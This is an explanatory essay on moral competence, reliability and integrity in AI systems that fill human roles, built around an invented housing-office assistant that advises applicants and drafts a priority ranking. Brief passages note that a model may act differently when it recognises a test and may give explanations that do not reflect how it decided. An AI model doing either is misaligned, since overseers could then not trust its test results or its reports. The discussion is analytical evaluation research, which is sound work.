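# Moral competence and integrity in AI systems that fill human roles

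## Machines in roles governed by human norms

People now rely on AI systems as advisers, carers, tutors and case handlers. Humans held these roles first, and each came with expectations about how its holder should behave. For example, an adviser should not steer clients towards whatever pays the adviser best, and a case handler should treat like cases alike. The study of moral competence in AI systems concerns what a system needs to meet such expectations and how to tell whether it does. Integrity, a related idea, means holding to one's standards across situations, under pressure and when nobody is watching, so that judgement, word and conduct agree. The subject draws on moral philosophy, psychology and robotics, and in recent years also on research into large language models, which learn to produce text from very large bodies of text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT.

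### Norms, sanctions and roles

A norm is a shared standard of what people may, must or must not do, and others uphold it by how they respond to breaches. Queuing is a familiar example. In the 1980s the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues sent assistants to push into 129 queues at railway stations, betting shops and other places in New York. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* (2008), the assistant stepped in between the third and fourth person, said in a neutral tone "I'd like to get in here", faced forward, and left when someone objected or after a minute. Somebody reacted in about half the queues, if only with a dirty look, and people physically removed the intruder in a tenth of all the queues.

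A sanction is any response that leaves someone worse off for breaking a norm, from a frown to exclusion from the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists correction, disapproving body language, gossip, ostracism and even violence among the ways people enforce norms. People enforce norms even when a breach does not directly harm them. Jarrett (2008), in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*, reports a survey of 238 fans waiting overnight for a concert in Philadelphia. The fans said that an intruder who pushed in behind them would upset them as much as one who pushed in ahead, although the intruder behind would not directly affect their own place. Reported feelings are weaker evidence than behaviour, and the people in Milgram's queues reacted far more often to an intruder directly in front of them. The survey's researchers also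 suspected a practical motive, since disorder anywhere in a queue threatens everyone's place.

Regular behaviour alone does not make a norm. Many people brush their teeth every morning, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that this habit does not depend on what they expect of others. One account in the same entry distinguishes norms by accountability, meaning that where there is a norm, people may praise or blame one another for how they behave.

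A normative community is a group whose members hold one another to shared norms. It can be very short-lived, like a queue, or last for centuries, like some professions. Communities can uphold bad norms, such as those that discriminate against women or minorities, so the fact that people enforce a norm does not show that anyone ought to follow it.

Role norms bind a person only because of the position that person holds. A doctor who learns of a patient's illness must keep it confidential, while a neighbour who hears of it has a much looser duty. *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (Simmons, 2012) quotes the philosopher Michael Hardimon's definition of a role obligation: "a moral requirement, which attaches to an institutional role". On Hardimon's definition, the function of the role determines the content of the requirement, so one has to know what case handling is for to know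 what a case handler owes people.

### A housing office and four parties

In an invented example, a city housing office has forty flats to let this year and nine hundred households on its list. The office uses an assistant that runs on a language model to advise applicants on which schemes they qualify for, which documents to send, and whether to wait or look elsewhere. The assistant also drafts the priority ranking for the flats, and a caseworker then reviews and signs it.

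This arrangement involves four parties. The developer is the company that made the system, and the operator is the housing office that deploys it. A user is anyone who deals with the system directly, such as an applicant who types in a question or a caseworker who opens the ranking it drafted. An affected person bears the system's effects without using it, such as an elderly man who applied on paper and is 212th in that ranking. The same person can be both a user and an affected person. An applicant who asks the assistant about documents is a user, but she is also affected by the ranking, because it decides whether she gets a flat and she has no hand in it.

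In its two jobs, the assistant owes each applicant honest, useful advice that serves that applicant's interests, and owes all the applicants together a fair ranking. These duties can conflict. Suppose a mother mentions that her son has asthma and that their flat is damp. Good advice would be to send a doctor's letter, because medical need raises a household's priority. If she sends it, she moves up the list, past families whose children are just as ill but who never thought to ask. Although the advice was correct and the letter is true, the ranking now partly reflects whose conversation with the assistant was more useful.

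A human housing officer can face the same conflict. Unlike people in a street queue, who can see someone push in, the man at place 212 on the list cannot see who passed him or why. In Milgram's queues, somebody objected about half the time. The list lacks that ordinary sanction, so the operator has to provide another safeguard.

### From ethical machines to moral competence

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor proposed an early scheme that sorts machines into four grades by their relation to ethics, which he explained for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine, for example, pays out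 the right amount and checks that the funds are there. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and reach a reasonable decision when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also makes such judgements, and has the features that people usually attribute to one another, such as consciousness and free will.

Moor advised engineers to aim for explicit ethical agents. He thought full ethical agents were too speculative a target and implicit ones too modest for increasingly autonomous machines. He also proposed judging machines by evidence, domain by domain, much as we judge human decision-makers. Evaluators could compare a machine's decisions with people's decisions, or ask the machine to justify its own. Moor preferred asking for justifications because people often disagree about ethics.

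Moor also cautioned that competence does not settle whether to hand a decision to a machine. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose someone's next meal, and that person might still justifiably prefer to choose it. He thought some cases favoured the machine, such as the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina, where human coordination had failed badly and a robot might have distributed help more fairly. The housing office's ranking of households for scarce flats is closer to the relief effort than to the meal, since no applicant could claim the right to decide the ranking alone.

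The grades are harder to apply than they look. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield applied them to his own robot, which simulated the consequences of each action open to it and chose an action by fixed rules for minimising harm. He placed it in the explicit grade, but conceded that it could not justify its decisions and called it an "ethical zombie". A label that fits such a machine does little to help an operator decide what to trust the machine with. The scheme is still a reference point, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

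Bertram Malle, a psychologist, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist, changed the question. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, proposed that any robot that works with, looks after or helps people must have moral competence, and they took the components of that competence from what is known about human beings. An engineer can work on each component, and an assessor can look for each, without first deciding whether the machine is a moral agent. There are four:

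- *Norms, and the language to discuss them.* The housing assistant needs the office's rules and its unwritten standards, along with concepts such as "permitted", "unfair" and "exception".
- *Moral cognition and affect.* It needs to notice that a case raises a moral issue and to judge it. In human beings this includes emotions such as empathy and resentment.
- *Moral decision-making and action.* It has to let those judgements govern the advice it gives and the ranking it drafts.
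- *Moral communication.* It has to explain and justify what it did to someone who objects, and to understand the objection.

A companion paper from the same year, *Think and Do the Right Thing*, shows why Scheutz and Malle thought a fixed set of rules would be inadequate. It describes a care robot with two duties towards a bedridden patient. The robot must keep the patient's pain as low as possible, and it must get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any medicine. One morning the patient is in severe pain and asks for a painkiller, which would be harmless, but the robot cannot reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down.

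A care robot may be unable to reach its supervisor for the permission it needs to give a painkiller to a patient in pain. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, O(A) means that the agent ought to do A. If A is giving the painkiller, the patient's pain yields O(A), the missing permission yields O(not A), and the robot cannot do both. Scheutz and Malle sketch a solution based on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Nobody can obtain the permission, so the duty to obtain it lapses. The robot may then also drop the ban on acting without permission, and it records this reasoning for the supervisor. Dropping the ban is open to doubt, because the rule may exist precisely for the hours when no supervisor is available. In that case, a robot that drops the rule whenever it cannot reach a supervisor defeats the rule's purpose. Deciding between these readings requires understanding what the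 rule is for, which the formulas do not contain.

Progress on the components was slow at first. In *Learning How to Behave* (2019), Malle and Scheutz judged that robots had "at best rudimentary moral competence". They considered it impossible to program the vast network of human norms in advance, and called for algorithms that would let machines learn and update norms.

### What language models changed

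Language models changed the norms component most. They learn a great deal about social expectations from text, without engineers writing the rules down. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict these expectations. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Then 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates were closer to the actual averages than any participant's own ratings were, and they accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages. Three models tested in August 2025 did better than between 96% and 99% of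 the participants.

The comparison somewhat favors the models, because each person gave a personal rating while the model had to guess the average, and individual ratings scatter around an average. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is itself an estimate of a shared standard, which is reasonable but does not make the tasks the same. For anyone deploying a system, the models' errors matter more. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, and it rated waving to a friend in one's own room as fairly inappropriate. The models also tended to err on the same scenarios, so a housing office that used one model to check another could miss mistakes that both make. The scenarios covered everyday American manners, which are a different body of knowledge from the norms of a housing officer's job.

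Moral communication changed almost as much. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that language models appear to give reasonable answers to moral quandaries, a task newspapers have given human columnists for over three centuries. As a result, Moor's preferred test, asking the machine for its justification, has become easy to run but much less informative. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, observes that a model often constructs its explanation after the decision, and that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The assistant could write the man at place 212 a courteous and sensible paragraph about his position that does not describe what put him there.

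The evidence on the other two components is mixed. Language models can discuss what is at stake in a case, which covers part of moral cognition, but there is little reason to credit them with the emotions that Malle and Scheutz included. On decision and action, the clearest change is in what people allow the systems to do. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note that language models are increasingly used as moral advisers and as autonomous agents that make ethical decisions. They surveyed 69 papers and found that evaluations mostly check whether a model's answers match human judgements on prepared scenarios. Such evaluations provide little evidence of how the assistant would behave at work, when an applicant presses it for a better place on the list.

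Whether these systems are moral agents also remains disputed. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not, because nothing in them owns an output as a commitment and no reasons guide it. Brophy assumes that they lack agency but considers this irrelevant to deployment, because an operator needs behaviour that reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do. In Brophy's view, the blame for failures probably lies with designers, companies and regulators together. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes agency from competence, and adds that even describing these systems in terms of competence is contested.

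The housing office can leave the question of agency open, because people will answer for the ranking whether or not the assistant is an agent. Keshet's other claim is harder to set aside. If no reasons guide the assistant's outputs, it might be reliable but would not be morally competent. Moral competence here means producing morally appropriate outputs *because of* the considerations that make them appropriate, whereas reliability is only how often a system behaves as required across a stated range of cases.

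Whoever decides whether to approve the assistant therefore has three questions to answer. What must the system be able to do before it may advise applicants and draft their ranking? Why might a good track record, such as two years of rankings that no caseworker had to correct, not be enough? And what can the office truthfully tell the man in 212th place, who depends on the system but never chose to use it?

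## How moral competence differs from reliability

Before anyone tests the housing assistant, the office has to decide whether to require only reliability or moral competence as well. The two standards need different evidence, and a record that shows the assistant is reliable may be weak evidence that it is morally competent.

### Performance and competence

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguished *moral competence* from *moral performance* in a February 2026 paper in *Nature*. Performance requires only morally appropriate outputs, while competence also requires that they rest on morally relevant considerations, according to a University of Alabama at Birmingham news article that draws on co-author Joshua May, a philosopher there (UAB Reporter, 2026). Suppose the assistant places a family with a sick child near the top of the list. If it did so because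 of the illness and the damp flat, the output is a sign of competence. If it did so simply because the family's file was long, and long files usually come from households in serious trouble, the assistant performed well on this case without showing competence.

The terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains, Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. When a person performs well, competence is often the natural explanation. This inference is weaker for a language model, because its training text probably included the standard moral test questions along with answers and commentary.

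Competence does not guarantee reliability, since a competent caseworker can still make mistakes on a busy day. Haas and colleagues nevertheless argue that proof of competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", and that such evidence is needed before a model helps with tasks such as allocating organs for transplant. May does not believe current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

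Definitions of moral competence vary. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Taken literally, that definition could include a system that does so for irrelevant reasons, but the paper's evaluation also examines reasoning, including whether a model notices that it needs more information. An operator who reads that a product is "morally competent" should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

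In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar divides moral competence into analytical and practical competence. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Practical competence is the disposition to act accordingly. A person can have one without the other, by knowing what they ought to do but being disinclined to do it, or by doing the right thing without being able to explain why. The assistant might likewise write an excellent essay on fair waiting lists and then draft an unfair waiting list.

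Lazar sets three conditions for moral character:

- enough moral understanding to know right from wrong
- enough coherence between that understanding and the system's dispositions that it acts on what it knows
- a moral outlook coherent enough that the first two conditions still hold in situations unlike those in training.

The evidence for the third condition is limited. Lazar's group wrote 100 sets of seven statements, with each statement stronger than the one before, and had models choose between these and unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose a statement more often as it gets stronger. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model without the later stages of training. They were more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training, which is a reason to be careful about unfamiliar ones. The test measured stated preferences, and Lazar does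 not expect models' real choices to match them.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose an office tests two systems on 1,000 old cases in which experienced caseworkers have already agreed whether the household should get medical priority. Both systems get 990 cases right.

System A bases its decisions on whether the file contains a doctor's letter. This works in 990 of the cases, because the letter and the need go together. System A gets the other ten wrong. For example, one household has a letter about a complaint that housing does not affect, and another has a seriously ill member but no letter. System B also makes ten errors, but they follow no pattern.

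The office then deploys the system it chose, and the assistant begins advising applicants to send doctor's letters. People with minor complaints send them, but people who applied on paper never hear the advice, so some of the sickest applicants have no letter. Misleading cases rise from 1% to 10%. System A's accuracy is 1 − *m*, where *m* is the share of misleading cases, while system B's is 99% whatever *m* is.

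| Share of misleading cases | A correct | B correct | Errors by A among 900 households | Errors by B among 900 households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the test) | 99% | 99% | 9 | 9 |
| 10% (in use) | 90% | 99% | 90 | 9 |
| 25% | 75% | 99% | 225 | 9 |

System A's test score really measured how rare misleading cases were in the old files. A's errors fall on the same kinds of people every time, including anyone who is ill and has no letter, while System B's are spread across the list. If B's errors are independent from one run to the next, running it three times and taking the majority answer cuts its error rate to about 0.03%. Repetition doesn't help A, because it gives the same wrong answer each time.

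An assessor who suspected that a system was relying on the letter could tell the two systems apart with twenty cases in which the letter misleads. A would fail all twenty, and B would have an 82% chance of passing them all. Outside an invented example, though, assessors are not told which cue a system follows, so they may not know what to test. B's steady performance does not prove competence either, because B might depend on another cue that still worked after this change but will fail after the next.

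Real models do respond to surface features. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, a technical-support agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already declined one because of the cost. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same morally relevant facts, and raised the stakes in five steps. With the stakes held fixed, rewording a scenario changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. No model was coherent across all three jobs, and success in one did not predict success in another.

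Both options in each scenario were defensible, so these shifts are not errors like A's. The scenarios were also simulations with a single yes-or-no decision. But a shift of 99 points means a model almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another, and no applicant should get a different answer because of phrasing.

Libert and colleagues propose to measure competence from behaviour alone, as a minimum that any system must meet whatever moral standard it serves. They check that verdicts hold steady under rewording, do not swing back and forth as stakes rise, are not close to a coin toss, and never favour an option that everyone involved considers worse. These checks rule out some incompetent systems without first requiring agreement on the right answers, but they let others through. System A would pass at least the first three, because it follows the letter just as faithfully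 in every wording and gives the same verdict however severe the illness becomes.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has no failures in testing. If it fails with probability *p* on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a run with no failures would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* once *n* is above about 30. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 1,000 cases without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

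The number of trials a system must complete without a failure rises quickly as the limit on its failure rate gets stricter. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 trials for a limit of one in ten, 299 for one in a hundred and 2,995 for one in a thousand. Many published tests have fewer than 2,995 trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight suites of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer to one in every thousand prompts on average, a suite of 313 prompts will find no harmful answers 73% of the time.

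The housing office might have two annual rankings that no caseworker corrected. If it counts each household's placement as a trial, it has 1,800 trials and a bound of about 0.17%, or one in 600. However, placements within a ranking are not independent, because a single flaw could misplace dozens of households. If the office instead counts each ranking as a trial, it has only two, and the exact formula gives a bound of 78%. The appropriate bound lies somewhere between these figures, and the office cannot tell where without knowing how errors cluster.

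A lack of corrections also doesn't show a lack of errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who finds no recorded harms to ask how thorough the detection methods were. A caseworker who reads only the top forty names on a list before signing it would never discover that an ill man further down had no letter.

The rule of three also assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the tested ones. If system A had passed 1,000 test cases, none of them misleading, its bound would be 0.3%. In use, with 10% misleading cases, it would fail more than thirty times as often. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for bounding the probability that the next case will reveal a failure nobody has seen before. The method can adjust for known differences between testing and use,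 so an office that expects more elderly applicants next year could allow for them, but it could not allow for a cue that nobody has noticed.

Asking about competence is useful in practice because a clean record supports predictions about cases like those already seen, and the mix of cases can change. If an office also has evidence that the assistant responds to illness and housing conditions themselves, it has some reason to expect good results after such a change.

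### Integrity as a further demand

A system that shows moral competence on one set of cases might not keep to the same standards on others. For example, an assistant that ranks applicants by need might weigh need properly in a routine ranking but give way when an applicant complains for the fifth time. Integrity requires it to keep to its standards despite the complaints, and to be accurate in whatever it tells applicants about how it ranks them.

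Philosophers disagree about what integrity is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* describes one view, based on Harry Frankfurt's work, that people have integrity when they bring their desires into harmony and wholeheartedly endorse the ones they act on. Another view, associated with Bernard Williams, is that integrity means holding to the commitments that give a person's life its character. Both views concern how a person's desires and commitments fit together, whatever their content. A standard counterexample is a used-car dealer who is wholeheartedly devoted to making money and lies whenever it helps a sale. He meets the formal conditions, but hardly anyone would say he has integrity. An assistant that always favoured the tenants who cost the office least would be consistent in the same way.

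Christine Korsgaard adds that people must act on principles their future selves could also endorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells her example, taken from Derek Parfit, of a young Russian nobleman who plans to make a fortune and give it away. He expects to become less generous with age, so he asks his wife to promise that the money will go to the poor even if he protests. The poor may well get the money, but Korsgaard thinks the nobleman is treating his future self as a stranger.

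An operator that surrounds an assistant with filters and sign-offs is in much the same position as the wife. These safeguards can make the assistant behave well, which is enough for some jobs, but that behavior is weak evidence of how it would act without them.

In research on organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed that people judge someone's trustworthiness by three qualities. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts them, for reasons other than profit. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. The three can vary independently. A mentor may be skilled and honourable but have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confide a mistake to them. Consistency is not enough for integrity, since a person may be consistently self-serving.

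For the housing assistant, ability includes knowing the rules of each scheme. Benevolence would mean giving an applicant advice that serves her, even when the office would prefer a shorter list. Integrity would mean applying the same standards to every household. Benevolence can work against fairness. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager who gives a favoured employee resources at others' expense, and the assistant must avoid similar favouritism when it ranks applicants.

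Their model also concerns *perceived* qualities, which explain why people trust but not whether they should. A chatbot with a warm manner could seem benevolent to thousands of applicants, whether or not it is. An assessor can use the three headings, but has to look for evidence of the qualities themselves.

### Trust and reliance

Most philosophers think trust involves more than relying on someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* traces much of this debate to Annette Baier, who observed that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. People rely on alarm clocks but don't feel betrayed when one breaks. Baier explained the difference by saying that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. Critics reply that we often trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and that a con artist relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

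Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitment rather than goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may count on the leftovers but has no right to feel betrayed when there are none, because nobody committed to providing them. For Hawley, people are trustworthy in some respect if they do what they are committed to doing, whatever their motive, and a role can create that commitment.

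This account suits public offices well. The housing office committed to ranking households by need, so the man at place 212 can fairly feel betrayed if it does something else, whether or not he thinks anyone there is fond of him.

Hawley's account has counterexamples too. Andrew Kirton describes a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers did their duty, and he felt betrayed. People sometimes trust someone in a role to recognize when to set a rule aside, which takes more than reliably following rules.

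Some theorists reject the distinction between trust and reliance and treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low. If they are right, a good enough record would justify trusting a machine. On Baier's view, people can only rely on the assistant, as they rely on an alarm clock, unless it can bear them goodwill. On Hawley's view, whether they can trust it depends on whether it can have commitments, which Keshet denies. The housing office can certainly have commitments, so it is safest to say that applicants rely on the assistant and trust the office.

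The difference affects advice as well as rankings. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) start from the near consensus that machines are not moral agents and cannot be held responsible for their outputs, and argue that this limits when those outputs can serve as reasons for belief. An applicant can take a housing officer's word that she qualifies partly because the officer is responsible for what he tells her. When an AI assistant tells her the same thing, someone at the office has to take responsibility for the answer.

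### Can a machine be morally competent?

Some writers think an operator doesn't need to settle this question. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of a heart monitor in an intensive care ward. Lives depend on it, yet nobody wants it to reflect on ethics. People can measure whether a system behaves dependably within tested limits, and relying on that leaves the moral judgement with them. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* goes further and holds that responsible agency, even in human beings, is the capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms, which would make reliable performance the competence that counts.

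Under either position, a low failure rate on a stated range of cases would be acceptable, with monitoring to confirm that live cases stay within that range. The argument is strong for heart monitors, which receive only a few kinds of signal. It is weaker for a job like ranking households, where the range of cases can shift unnoticed, as it did for system A.

Lazar argues that as AI agents take on more kinds of work, they face a "combinatorial explosion" of possible situations that no list of rules can cover. Having people review every decision would cancel much of the benefit of using the agents. A filter that blocks improper actions would face the same difficulty, because it would have to identify which actions are improper. Lazar concedes that developers could keep an agent's job so narrow that it requires little interpretation, though he thinks this would waste much of the potential value.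 His disagreement with Van Wynsberghe and Robbins is therefore partly about how narrow agents' jobs will stay.

Lazar's view calls for evidence from unfamiliar cases. A system's verdict should change when a morally relevant fact changes but not when an irrelevant one does, and Haas and colleagues also propose testing for this. Lazar describes his research as a bet, since a better grasp of reasons may not lead to better conduct.

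A third group thinks that real competence requires something machines lack. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that current models have no moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, uses imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but experience nothing to argue that algorithms are not moral agents. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the whole project of building ethics into machines rests on a misunderstanding of ethics.

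Other arguments concern accountability. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) notes that designers can easily make a system respond to incentives, and can just as easily switch that response off. Blame and the threat of dismissal help keep officials to their norms, but they can't be relied on to do the same for such a system. The paper concludes that public bodies must place AI systems within complete networks of human moral agency. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) also holds that moral responsibility requires moral agency, including moral cognition, but argues that AI systems may eventually become candidates for it.

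No number of correct rankings would satisfy people who think moral competence requires concern or accountability. Those who require concern would want evidence that outcomes matter to the system, and there is no agreed test for that. Those who require accountability would want the system to have something at stake that its designers could not remove. Until such a system exists, they would want named people to answer for each decision. Requiring concern may ask too much of a housing assistant, since a bored official who ranks households fairly has still done the job. The accountability argument is harder to answer, because the man at place 212 needs someone to hold to account.

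Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the most favourable recent assessment in *Artificial Persons* (2026). They start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that citizens need a sense of justice, meaning that they act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Rawls was worried about people who keep to fair terms only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar infer that the difference lies in what someone would do if circumstances changed, not in what they feel. A machine without feelings could in principle have such a disposition. They call this possibility "already partially realized" but deny that any current system has the full capacity.

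Part of their case is that models can already pick out the morally relevant features of new situations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which Lazar co-wrote, found that when leading models wrote marking guides for moral analyses, they included 83% to 89% of the considerations in guides written by people. This result concerns competence in analysis, so it is compatible with the unstable decisions that Libert and colleagues found in simulated jobs.

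Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would accept two kinds of evidence. Testers can vary the circumstances, for example by giving a system a majority position in a vote and then a minority one, and see whether it keeps to the same principles when they put it at a disadvantage. Researchers can also look inside a model to learn whether a principle contributed to a decision. Neither check is possible to the same degree with people, whose motives, as Kant observed, are uncertain even to themselves. But a system may behave differently when it recognises a test.

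Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also say the commitment could come from a built-in monitor that intercepts improper actions. Korsgaard would probably compare this monitor to the nobleman's wife.

The housing office can hold the assistant to different standards for different tasks. Reliability within tested limits is a reasonable standard for telling applicants which documents a scheme requires, because the rules are written down, the questions are of a few kinds, and a caseworker can correct a mistake when the papers arrive. Ranking applicants requires more than reliability, because the cases vary widely, the people harmed by an error cannot see it, and the assistant's own advice changes the files it will later rank. For this task, the office should require evidence that the assistant responds to need itself, even under pressure and without review. If the office cannot get that evidence, it can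 leave the ranking to a caseworker and give the assistant a narrower task, such as collecting the facts from each file. In either case, the man at place 212 should know the name of the person responsible for his ranking.

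## Working out which norms a role carries

An office that asks for evidence that its assistant responds to need has already decided to rank applicants by need. It still has to decide what else the assistant owes people, such as whether it should volunteer advice or keep an applicant's confidences. Research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as they should, often leaves such choices open. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 papers on socially desirable AI behaviour. Annotators read each title and abstract and labelled the behaviour the researchers were aiming for. The most frequent label was "underspecified", although some full papers may be clearer than their abstracts.

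### Five candidate standards

Suppose an applicant asks the assistant to write that her whole flat is damp, when only the bathroom is. She also qualifies for a little-known transfer scheme, but the office has told the assistant not to mention the scheme unless someone asks. Five standards could guide the assistant:

- *The user's preferences.* She wants the exaggerated letter, so the assistant writes it. She would also want to hear about the scheme, if she knew it existed.
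- *The operator's instructions.* The assistant keeps quiet about the scheme. An office may decide which schemes to run, but an instruction like this one saves staff time at the applicants' expense.
- *The law.* It binds the office whatever else the office chooses. However, it mostly sets a minimum, and lawful advice can still be poor advice.
- *General ethics.* Honesty rules out the letter. Kindness favours mentioning the scheme, but it does not settle how much unrequested advice an official owes, or whether asthma outranks overcrowding.
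- *The norms of the role.* A good housing adviser tells people what they qualify for and refuses to misstate their circumstances.

Role norms give the most specific answers, but they aren't enough on their own. The law limits them, the operator decides what the job is, and role norms can be wrong by the standards of general ethics. The main alternative in current research is to optimise for preferences, and Dönmez and Falenska counted 75 papers that treat alignment this way.

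### Preferences as evidence

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and developers train the system to produce answers that this model scores highly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this practice works but that its users misdescribe it. The raters answer questions such as how well a response follows its instructions, so they are judging whether it is good *of its kind* rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Their choices are evidence about the standard that is the real target, such as helpfulness.

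People form preferences from their values and reasons, and change them as they learn, reflect or get used to their circumstances. When someone's preferences conflict over time, a system meant to satisfy them needs a further standard to decide which ones count. This is an argument for making that standard the system's target, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using the norms appropriate to the system's role. For a general-purpose assistant, that means the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant does not presume to know what a person wants. It leaves hard choices to that person and helps them choose with better information. It respects their values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and does not manipulate them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to harm them.

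Serving many people at once raises a further difficulty. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a decision-maker and everyone affected satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and share the same beliefs, and the decision-maker prefers whatever they all prefer, then it must value an outcome *x* as a weighted sum:

U(*x*) = *w*₁U₁(*x*) + *w*₂U₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙU ₙ(*x*)

Here Uᵢ(*x*) is how good the outcome is for person *i*, and *wᵢ* is a fixed weight. With equal weights, the housing office would maximise the sum by giving its forty flats to the forty households that would gain most. This resembles ranking by need, but the result depends on how the office measures the gains. If it asks households how badly they want a flat, it rewards those who plead hardest. People also adapt to what is available to them, as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have pointed out, so the man at place 212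 may have stopped minding the cold and report only a small gain. To correct for this, the office would need a standard such as medical need, which would then determine the ranking.

The argument is weaker for advice to one person. An office could tell the assistant to serve the applicant's *informed* preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more, and the assistant would then mention the transfer scheme. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, though it fails when a person's values change. They also accept that learning from preferences is adequate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade one value against another.

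Role ideals face a similar objection, since somebody has to say what a good assistant is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and they favour justifying those standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. If no agreement is possible, developers could use the norms that people *would* agree to, or let each party run its own system. But in practice somebody has to guess what people would agree to, and separate systems cannot help when nine hundred households want the same forty flats. A vote would not be enough either, because a majority who applied online could vote to put online applicants first.

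Later papers mostly share the doubts about preferences but differ over what should replace them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system can satisfy people by changing what they want, so their satisfaction doesn't show that it respected them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that role-appropriate standards may override preferences in some circumstances. The main alternative is in *Position* (2026), a workshop paper that also rejects aggregated preferences but proposes a single minimum set of shared aspirations for AI, such as being accurate rather than flattering. Those aspirations would rule out the exaggerated letter but would not rank two households with honest letters, so the office would still need the norms of the role.

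### How professional norms differ from general ones

Some of what a profession requires would be wrong, or at least odd, in anyone else. A doctor may ask a stranger intrusive questions, and may put great effort into one patient even when a scarce treatment would do more good elsewhere. A lawyer takes the client's side in a dispute, whereas people generally expect a bystander to be even-handed. A faithful translator of a misogynistic text will reproduce its misogyny. However, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) cites the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's argument that the reasons a role supplies are not absolute, so holding a role does not excuse everything a person does in it.

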